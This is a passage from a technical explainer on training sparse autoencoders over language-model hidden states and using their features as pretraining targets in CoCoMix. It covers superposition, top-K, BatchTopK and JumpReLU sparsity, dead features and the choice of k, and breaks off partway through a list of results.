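# Sparse autoencoder features as concept targets for training language models, and the role of top-K selection

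## Hidden states, sparse features and training targets

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features. Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023 to make the models' internal states readable, and many of the features tracked things a person can recognise, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In February 2025 a group at Meta introduced Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix), which trains a new language model to predict features taken from an older, smaller one, along with the next piece of text. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained this way needed 21.5% less text to match ordinary training.

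Ordinary training gives a language model one target at each position, the next token (a word or a piece of one). Many tokens are words like "the" or "a", and Tack and colleagues argue that a model needs a great deal of text to learn meaning from such superficial targets. Features are meant to provide a richer target. Whether they do depends on what they are, and understanding that requires looking first at the vectors they come from.

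### The hidden state

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Two components in each layer read the vectors and add something to them. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token's vector separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the result as a running sum:

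$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

Here *a* and *m* are the outputs of attention and the MLP at layer *i*, and researchers call the sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of that sum for one token at one layer. The version of GPT-2 that CoCoMix uses as its teacher has 12 layers, so a passage of 1,000 tokens produces 12,000 hidden states, each with 768 numbers.

A simple linear map can recover much about the text from these vectors, such as a word's part of speech or which noun a pronoun refers to, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) notes in its short survey of the field. But no single one of the 768 numbers has to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why for word embeddings, the vectors at the bottom of the stack. If every vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next set of weights undoes the multiplication,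 every coordinate changes but the model's output stays the same. Roughly the same argument applies to the hidden state. The architecture doesn't favor its axes, so there is little reason to expect concepts to lie along them.

A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP. Its axis does have a special standing, because its value passes through a nonlinear function of its own. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron writes to the hidden state by adding its activation times one fixed vector. If concepts line up with axes anywhere in a transformer, they most likely do so in the neurons.

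### More concepts than dimensions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis became the standard explanation. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, that a vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present, and that there are more of these directions than dimensions. The directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and their overlap makes one active concept register weakly as several others. The overlap can be small because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions. Rare concepts also interfere less with each other because they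 seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do this. They trained a network to squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

With five features and two numbers to hold them, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when features were usually present. When features were rare, it stored more of them, with some overlap. In larger versions, the extra features first appeared in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Without the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the network did not store extra features.

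Five feature directions spaced evenly around a circle illustrate what the ReLU does. When one feature is fully on, its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, read 0.31, and the two on the far side read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings and a bias of −0.31 removes the other two, leaving only the correct feature, somewhat weakened. When two features are on at once, their readings add up and this method can fail, so it helps only when features are rare. These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

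A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires in two unrelated situations, even though no features overlap. A LessWrong note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives a simpler case, in which features are orthogonal but don't line up with the neurons.

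By late 2026, the premise that neurons are unreadable was in dispute. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons almost completely reproduced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an account as compact as the one sparse autoencoder features gave. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have expanded from one concept to related ones. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model and its loss rose by only 2.9%, though they grant that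 some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the hidden state at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

One objection comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a little-known group, inneratom-ai (2026). It allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each one needed. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number a person would have to read rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

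The case against neurons looks weaker than it did in 2023, and someone persuaded by the 2026 work might take targets from them instead of from the hidden state. But these results concern only the units inside the MLP. The hidden state is a sum of the outputs of thousands of neurons and the attention components, and its 768 coordinates are no easier to interpret than before. Taking targets from the hidden state still requires a way to decompose it.

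### Taking a hidden state apart

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind has to do so through a code in which only a few entries differ from zero. The motive, as Peng and colleagues put it, is that a whole body of text may span a great many concepts while any one passage contains few. The encoder first gives every feature in the dictionary a score, its pre-activation:

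$$p = E(h - b) + a$$

Top-K selection then keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero:

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}(p)$$

The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from what is left:

$$\hat{h} = Dc + b$$

Each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one feature, so the reconstructed hidden state is a weighted sum of *k* directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants *a* and *b* until the squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction is small over a large number of hidden states. The training objective doesn't specify which concepts to find. Many versions also set to zero any negative entry that top-K selection keeps. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* defines the code geometrically, as the point nearest to *p* among all codes with no negative entries and at most *k* positive ones.

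Top-K selection can discard part of the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 0.5, 1) and the dictionary holds four directions: (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (−1,0,0). Ignoring the constants, each feature's score is its dot product with the hidden state, which gives 3, 0.5, 1 and −3. With *k* = 2, the first and third features are kept and the decoder returns (3, 0, 1). The squared error is 0.25, or 2.4% of the hidden state's squared length of 9 + 0.25 + 1 = 10.25. With *k* = 1, only the first feature is kept and the squared error rises to 1.25, or 12.2%.

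Top-K ranks concepts only by activation size, so it drops the weakest first and removes it entirely. It would drop the 0.5 even if that value represented a negation on which the next word depended.

The fourth feature lies on the same axis as the first but points in the opposite direction. Its score of −3 is as large in magnitude as any, but top-K ranks by signed value, so the feature stays off. It would turn on for a hidden state of (−3, 0.5, 1). Two concepts that never occur together can share a dimension in this way, as in the opposite pairs found in the toy networks.

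The autoencoder that CoCoMix uses has 32,768 features and a *k* of 32, so one feature in 1,024 is active on a given token. The features' directions share 768 dimensions, about 43 to each, so they cannot all be perpendicular or opposite to one another. A plain dot product would pick up traces of neighbouring features, and the encoder therefore learns its own scoring weights.

By 2006 there was already a literature on efficient algorithms for sparse coding, which describes each input with a few elements from a large dictionary. Peng and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to work on images. In that account, Coates and Ng obtained sparse codes in 2011 by penalising large ones, and Makhzani and Frey replaced the penalty with top-K selection in 2014, calling the result k-sparse autoencoders. The learned features were things like edges. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Cunningham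 and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Gao and colleagues brought top-K selection to large language models in 2024 and released the GPT-2 autoencoder that CoCoMix relies on. In February 2025 Tack and colleagues reported what was, to the best of their knowledge, the first use of sparse autoencoders in pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from raw text. They published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

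### A feature, its name and its use as a target

The CoCoMix paper uses the word "concept" in several senses. One entry in its demonstrations, "concept 23843: site address related", helps distinguish them.

Number 23,843 is a feature, meaning one coordinate of the autoencoder's code, with one column of the decoder as its direction. Other papers call this a "latent". The feature exists once the autoencoder has finished training, even if no one ever examines it. Its name, "Site address related", is a guess at what it responds to. There are too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers usually show a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. Peng and colleagues explain that researchers can check a name by having a model mark new texts for the named concept and comparing those marks with the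 feature's actual values.

A target is a feature's index, such as 23,843, that the model in training must predict at a given position in the text. Training doesn't use the feature's name. If feature 23,843 were misnamed and really tracked full stops in the middle of words, the model would learn exactly the same thing, and only people reading its predictions would be misled. An accurate name doesn't guarantee a useful target either, because a feature can match a concept perfectly and have no bearing on the next token.

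There is a little evidence for this particular name. Tack and colleagues amplified the feature in GPT-2 and in the student, then prompted both with "The best platform for buying tickets is the", and both produced web addresses. However, this is one hand-picked prompt, and a website would be a natural continuation even without the amplification.

### From teacher to student

The full CoCoMix procedure runs as follows.

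1. Run the teacher, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, over the training text and take its hidden state at the sixth layer for every token.
2. Encode each hidden state with the sparse autoencoder, which keeps 32 features.
3. Give every feature in the dictionary an attribution score, an estimate of how much it changes the teacher's prediction of the next token. The score is the feature's pre-activation multiplied by the gradient of the teacher's loss. Keep the four highest. Their indices are the targets.
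4. Feed the same text to the student. A linear layer reads the student's own hidden state and produces 32,768 scores, and an extra term in the training loss pushes the scores of the four targets up.
5. Keep the highest of the student's scores, compress them into a single vector, and insert it into the sequence after the token's hidden state, where the student's later layers can use it.

The teacher and the autoencoder are needed only during training. Afterwards the student produces the scores by itself, and step 5 continues for every token the student reads or writes.

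Top-K selection therefore happens three times, on different sets of numbers. Selection on the autoencoder's code keeps the features that are strongest in the teacher's hidden state. Selection on the attribution scores keeps the features that matter most to the teacher's prediction. Selection on the student's predictions determines what the student's later layers receive, even when those predictions are wrong. Tack and colleagues do not give a separate *k* for the student, but their count of active parameters is consistent with a value of 32.

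A feature can be weaker than another but have more influence on the teacher's loss. In the earlier example with *k* = 1, where only the first feature survived, suppose the loss is eight times as sensitive to the second feature as to the first. With gradients of 1 and 8, the attribution scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the second feature becomes a target even though the autoencoder's top-K set it to zero. Tack and colleagues deliberately allow this by multiplying the gradient by the pre-activation, the value before top-K is applied, so that features outside the surviving 32 can still qualify. The autoencoder's *k* therefore affects which features the autoencoder learns, but it does not strictly limit which of them the student may have to predict.

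## Training a top-K sparse autoencoder on hidden states

The autoencoder used in CoCoMix comes from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024). The student's targets therefore depend on choices that OpenAI's researchers made for another purpose, finding interpretable features in GPT-2 and GPT-4. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, 32 of them active on any token. Its encoder and decoder together hold about 50 million weights, 40% as many as GPT-2.

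### Choosing the hidden states

A sparse autoencoder is trained on one layer of one model. In CoCoMix that model is the teacher, which must process all of the student's training text, so a small teacher saves computation. A small teacher also needs a smaller dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that, with *k* fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. But a larger model may provide better concepts. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found features for text inside quotation marks and for tokens that break a repeated pattern. In GPT-4, they found features for one idea expressed in several languages and for technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

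OpenAI's researchers wanted a layer that held many features but had not yet specialised in predicting the next token. They read GPT-2's states three quarters of the way through the network and GPT-4's five sixths of the way through. CoCoMix takes its states from near the middle, at what Tack and colleagues call the 6th of 12 layers. Tack and colleagues do not report comparing layers. The example code in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), the repository for the released autoencoders, counts layers from zero, so layer 6 there is the seventh.

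An autoencoder learns only from the hidden states that its training text produces, so the choice of text matters. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists an autoencoder from the same release for a neighbouring layer. That autoencoder was trained on 64-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Tack and colleagues also train the student on OpenWebText, but in 1,024-token passages, where about 94% of the positions come later than any position in a 64-token passage. Gao and colleagues suspected that 64 tokens were too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

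Normalisation affects how much weight each hidden state gets in training. For the same relative error, squared error grows with the square of a hidden state's length, so a state ten times as long as the others counts a hundred times as much. Gao and colleagues subtract from each hidden state the average of its own coordinates, then scale it to length one. They believe one of the main effects is to give the first tokens in a passage less weight.

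A larger dictionary lowers the reconstruction error but takes longer to train. For GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6, so doubling the dictionary requires about 1.5 times as many tokens.

### Sparsity rules

Reconstruction error alone gives the autoencoder no reason to keep its code sparse. Bricken and colleagues applied a ReLU to the scores and added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations:

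$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

The penalty shrinks useful activations as well as unnecessary ones. If a feature's direction has length one and is at right angles to the others, and its correct value is *s*, then its part of the loss is (*s* − *c*)² + λ*c*, which is smallest at *c* = *s* − λ/2. Every nonzero activation is therefore too small by λ/2. For the earlier hidden state (3, 0.5, 1) and λ = 1, the first three activations become 2.5, 0 and 0.5, and the squared error is 0.75. Top-K selection with *k* = 2 keeps the same two features at their correct values of 3 and 1, which reduces the error to 0.25.

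Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage in trained autoencoders by fixing which features were active and adjusting only the activation values to reduce the error. The values tended to rise in the L1 autoencoders but showed no such trend in the top-K ones. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network with known features and found that the values rose by 22.5% under L1 and fell by 0.05% under top-K.

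Top-K selection needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. It also sets the number of active features directly, whereas researchers using an L1 penalty have to try several values of its coefficient λ to get the number they want. Gao and colleagues found that top-K gave a better trade-off between sparsity and error than L1 on GPT-2 with 32,768 features. However, top-K assigns exactly *k* features to every token, whether it is a full stop or part of a dense technical term. Gao and colleagues called this likely suboptimal and suggested constraining the average number of active features instead.

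Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did so. For a batch of *n* tokens, BatchTopK pools all the pre-activations *P* and keeps the *n* × *k* largest:

$$C = \mathrm{TopK}_{n \times k}(P)$$

Suppose *k* = 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with scores 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and the other with 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Ordinary top-K keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only 2 for the second.

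This makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues remove that dependence by switching to a fixed threshold, the smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{c_{ij} : c_{ij} > 0\}\right]$$

With an average of 32 active features per token, their autoencoders had lower reconstruction error than top-K autoencoders on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and degraded the models' predictions less. Some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. A cluster at the low end came from the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

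JumpReLU instead gives each feature its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, leave a score unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and otherwise set it to zero. They penalise the number of active features, written as the L0 norm, whatever the size of the activations:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_0$$

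Counting features avoids shrinkage but makes the thresholds hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually switches no feature on or off, so the gradient for any one hidden state is zero. But the average loss over many hidden states changes smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its gradient from the scores within a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if a feature that barely clears it reduces the error by less than λ, and lowers the threshold if the reduction is larger.

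On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat top-K. Bussmann and colleagues compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK on reconstruction error and on how well each preserved the model's predictions. BatchTopK did better on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level but preserved the predictions better only at *k* = 16. Unlike top-K, JumpReLU requires tuning λ, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a variant of the penalty designed to produce a chosen number of active features.

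The autoencoder in CoCoMix is older than both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its models, and BatchTopK looks like the better-supported choice for anyone rebuilding the GPT-2 autoencoder today. But these comparisons measured reconstruction and, in one case, interpretability, and none used the features as training targets.

### Why unselected features stop learning

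Top-K selection also determines which features can learn. Write *e* for the error *h* − *ĥ*, *D*ᵢ for a feature's direction in the decoder and *E*ᵢ for its row of scoring weights in the encoder. If the feature is among the *k* selected, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial D_i} = -2\,c_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_i} = -2\,(D_i \cdot e)\,(h - b)$$

If a feature is not selected, its activation *c*ᵢ is zero. A small change in the feature's score leaves the activation at zero, so the derivative of *c*ᵢ with respect to the score is also zero.

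In the earlier example with *k* = 2, the error is (0, 0.5, 0). The second feature points exactly in that direction and could remove the error, but it receives no gradient because it was not selected. The selected features also receive no gradient from this hidden state, because they are at right angles to the error.

On each token, only 32 of the GPT-2 autoencoder's 32,768 features receive a gradient. That is harmless if different features are selected on different tokens. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments, enough for each of 32,768 features to be selected 128 times per batch on average. But a feature that is never selected does not change, while the selected features keep adapting to the data. It stays dead unless changes in the other parameters bring it into the top 32.

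Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. The average feature in the GPT-2 autoencoder would be active almost 10,000 times over that span. They found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in a GPT-2 autoencoder with about two million features. They also cite an earlier Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

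Dead features, which top-K never selects, waste part of the dictionary. They could also harm CoCoMix, because a dead feature could still get a high attribution score and become a target. Tack and colleagues do not report how many of the 32,768 features are dead.

### The auxiliary loss and the scaling results

Gao and colleagues used two countermeasures. The simpler one is to start each feature's scoring weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially responds to the same direction it writes. The other is an auxiliary loss that gives dead features a task of their own, which is to reconstruct whatever the live features missed:

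$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

For each hidden state, the 512 dead features with the highest scores produce *ê*, a reconstruction of the error. The weight α is 1/32, small enough to keep the main task dominant. Dead features now receive gradients and move toward parts of the hidden state that the live features represent poorly, where they are more likely to be among the top *k*. The extra term increases training compute by about 10%.

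With both measures, only 7% of features were dead in the largest autoencoder Gao and colleagues trained, which had 16 million features. The auxiliary loss also works on other kinds of input. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained on vectors that each represent the abstract of a scientific paper. They used 2*k* dead features in the loss instead of 512 and ended with no dead features.

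With feature death under control, Gao and colleagues could study how error changes with size. They trained the 16-million-feature autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 hidden states and fitted a formula to a series of smaller ones, with *n* for the number of features:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

*L* is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average hidden state. With CoCoMix's settings of *n* = 32,768 and *k* = 32, the formula gives about 0.47 for GPT-4. Doubling the dictionary size lowers this only to about 0.45. The second term doesn't depend on *n*, so about 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum of directions does not capture. GPT-2's error at the same settings may differ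 from these GPT-4 values.

These results left open why the same method produces few dead features on one model and many on another.

### Activation outliers

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-K autoencoders with identical settings on language, vision, protein and genome models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead features ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Because the settings were identical, these differences had to come from the activations.

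The layers with many dead features had a few coordinates that were large and nearly constant across all inputs. Simon and colleagues explain the effect by splitting a feature's score at the start of training, when the biases are zero, into two parts. With μ for the average activation vector,

$$p_i = E_i \cdot \mu + E_i \cdot (h - \mu)$$

A feature's pre-activation is the sum of a constant part, which is the same for every input, and a part that depends on the input's content. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose weight on that coordinate is 0.01 gets about 10 added to its pre-activation on every input and is always active, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about 10 subtracted and is never active. The random initial weights therefore determine whether most features are always or never active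 before training begins.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

A feature can die because its score is always negative, or because its score is sometimes positive but never among the top *k*. Under the assumption that the varying part of the score follows a bell curve, they derive the expected share of dead features at initialisation. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

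$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

*C* is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs, and *t*ₖ is the number of standard deviations a feature must be above the average feature to rank in the top *k*. For AlphaFold3, γ is about 15, so with 8,192 features and *k* = 64, the second formula predicts that 98% of features are dead, the share Simon and colleagues measured before training. The approximation is accurate only when γ is above about 3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that were always negative and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top *k*.

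Training revives some of these features, but slowly. In experiments on synthetic data, features that were dead only because others outscored them recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the features selected early on shrank. Features with permanently negative scores recovered only when training had adjusted the bias *b* to cancel the average vector. With γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. The auxiliary loss could not revive the always-negative features because it first applies a ReLU to their scores, which again leaves them without a gradient. It helped at moderate γ, mainly by keeping other features from turning negative during training.

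Setting *b* to the center of the activations at the start of training removes the constant part of the score. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. This cut the share of dead features at initialization from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without any auxiliary loss. On ESM3, a centered autoencoder with 2,048 features also captured more of the 187 known biological concepts than an uncentered one with 8,192 features (100 versus 73).

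In Evo1, a genome model, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variation in the activations. After centering, 73% of features were still dead at initialisation because only those aligned with these few directions could be among the top K. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, removed the problem.

This remedy would help CoCoMix little, because GPT-2's γ is below 1 and Gao and colleagues already initialised *b* at the geometric median. For the same reasons, outliers are unlikely to explain the 90% death rate in their two-million-feature GPT-2 autoencoder. A dictionary that large probably has too many features for the number of places in the top K. The finding would matter more for targets from a different kind of teacher, such as a protein model.

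### What to measure during training

Reconstruction error shows whether the autoencoder is still improving and how much of the hidden state the sparse code leaves out. The reported value depends on how the squared error is normalized. OpenAI's example code divides it by the squared length of the hidden state, as in the earlier worked example. Gao and colleagues divide it by the squared error from always predicting the average hidden state. Suppose the average hidden state has a squared length of 9 and individual states differ from it by a mean squared distance of 1. The mean squared length of the states is then 10, so a squared error of 0.5 is 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second. The second is more informative because it doesn't make an autoencoder look accurate for merely reproducing the average.

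The share of dead features determines the effective size of the dictionary. If 70% of 32,768 features are dead, at most about 9,800 remain for the concepts. A low share doesn't guarantee useful features, since a feature active on nearly every input also counts as alive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of features in their autoencoders were active on more than 10% of tokens, but that these tended to be harder to interpret.

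Researchers test whether the missing part of the hidden state matters to the model, which neither measurement shows, by replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and recording how much the next-token loss rises. They often report this rise as a share of the rise caused by setting the hidden state to zero. By that standard, the 16-million-feature autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But zeroing the hidden state raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the loss with that of models trained on less compute, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

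Of these measurements, the added loss matters most for CoCoMix, because Tack and colleagues calculate attribution scores with the reconstruction in place of the hidden state. If that substitution makes GPT-2's predictions much worse, the scores measure each concept's influence on the worsened predictions rather than on GPT-2's usual ones. Tack and colleagues do not report the added loss.

An autoencoder could do well on all of these measurements and still have meaningless features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with *k* = 1 and an unlimited dictionary could give every hidden state its own feature. The error would be zero, the model's predictions would be unchanged and no feature would have to be dead, but the dictionary would only be a list of hidden states.

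Bal found a milder version of this in the toy network, which represented 22 known features. The top-K autoencoder with *k* = 13 had the lowest reconstruction error, 0.00031, but its dictionary contained close matches for only 11% of the known features. With *k* = 4, the error was 34 times as high, and the dictionary contained close matches for all 22. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 closely matching features were still never active when the feature they matched was present.

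Recognisable features can also come from the input data alone. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained top-K autoencoders on GraphCast, DeepMind's weather-forecasting network, and found features that followed daily and seasonal cycles. They repeated the procedure on a copy of GraphCast with random weights and found such features again. However, the trained network's features corresponded more closely to weather patterns, while those from the random copy mostly marked particular regions of the globe.

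## Setting k and seeing which concepts survive

By 2026 there was good evidence that *k* affects which directions a sparse autoencoder learns. If *k* is too small, features that should each track one concept end up tracking several. Researchers have usually treated *k* only as a trade-off between a short code and a low reconstruction error, which makes any intermediate value look like a reasonable compromise.

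### The competition for places

On each token, top-K keeps the *k* features with the highest pre-activations. A concept can be dropped because it is weak, like the 0.5 in the earlier example, or because a feature for something that isn't in the text has a higher pre-activation. Suppose a hidden state consists of concept A at strength 3 and concept B at strength 1, at right angles to each other. The dictionary also has a feature C, whose direction overlaps A's by 0.5 and B's not at all. If the pre-activations are plain dot products, they are 3 for A, 1.5 for C and 1 for B. With *k* = 2, the code contains A and C but not B.

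Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that introduced top-K selection to autoencoders, worked out when this cannot happen. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, and let *z*₁ and *z*ₖ be the strengths of the strongest and weakest of the *k* concepts present. Selection by dot product finds exactly the right concepts if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

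This is because interference can raise an absent feature's score to at most *k*μ*z*₁ and lower a present one's by at most the same amount. With *k* = 32 and equally strong concepts, the guarantee requires μ to be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. But no arrangement of 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions has a μ below about 0.036, so the guarantee does not apply to the autoencoder in CoCoMix. Many of its selections may still be right, since the condition is stricter than necessary and a learned encoder can do better than plain dot products.

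Rare concepts are at a disadvantage during training because the loss is an average over tokens, and a feature for something that appears once in a million tokens does little to reduce it. If a rare concept does get a feature, top-K selection keeps it as easily as a common one when it is strong on its own token. Concepts that occur together also compete for features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that nearly 14% of features were dead in a top-K autoencoder trained on Pythia 70M, a small open model. It attributes this to the autoencoder learning nearly identical features for frequent patterns and leaving related concepts without any. An alternative design that penalises very active features more heavily cut the share to about 1%, with around 32 features active.

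A fixed *k* also gives every token the same number of active features, however many concepts the token involves. If *k* is 32, a token that involves 5 concepts also activates the 27 features with the next highest scores, while a token that involves 60 has at least 28 concepts left out. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) gives an example of such surplus features from Gemma 2 9B. On a single passage about muscle chemistry, chosen to illustrate the point, a top-K autoencoder with *k* = 80 responded to words like "been" and "aimed" as well as to the technical terms.

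### Strokes and whole digits

Makhzani and Frey had already found that *k* changes which features an autoencoder learns. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 features on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At *k* = 100 the features were small local marks. At *k* = 40 they were longer strokes, because fewer features had to cover the whole digit. At *k* = 10 they were too large to divide the digit into parts.

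To find out which features were most useful, Makhzani and Frey trained a simple classifier on them and measured its error rate. They did the same with 4,000 features on NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

| Images | Raw pixels | Largest *k* | Middle *k* | Smallest *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.20% | 1.54% (*k* = 40) | 1.35% (*k* = 25) | 2.10% (*k* = 10) |
| NORB | 23% | 10.4% (*k* = 200) | 8.6% (*k* = 150) | 9.5% (*k* = 75) |

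The middle value of *k* worked best on both datasets, but it was six times as large on one as on the other. The best MNIST result came from training with *k* = 25 and then giving the classifier the 75 largest activations, so the best *k* for learning a dictionary isn't necessarily the best *k* for using it.

At very small values of *k*, such as 15, the autoencoder also quickly assigned single features to whole groups of similar digits. It kept selecting those features, and the rest died. Makhzani and Frey prevented this by starting at *k* = 100 and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

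A classifier's error rate shows that some features are more useful than others, but not whether they match the true parts of a handwritten digit, because nobody has a list of those parts.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, avoided this problem by making artificial hidden states out of concepts they had chosen. Each concept is a direction at right angles to all the others. A hidden state is the sum of the directions of the active concepts, each multiplied by a random strength. The average number of active concepts, which they call the true L0, is therefore known and is the natural value for *k*.

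Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest model has five concepts in 20 dimensions. Each is active 40% of the time, so two are active on average (the true L0 is 2). The first concept has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on this data. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features, k, so k can be fractional. With k = 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions. With k = 1.8, it started from the correct solution, but during training its features for the other four concepts each picked up part of the first concept's direction, and none of one another's.

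When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reversed the correlation, so that the first concept tended to be absent when the others were present, the four features included a negative amount of the first concept. With no correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as *k* fell, and below 1.7 the features had almost no resemblance to the concepts. Negative mixing could be very common in real text, where most topics are unrelated. They give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

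A larger model has 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. They trained autoencoders on it at three values of *k*:

- At 11, the autoencoder learned every concept exactly.
- At 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct.
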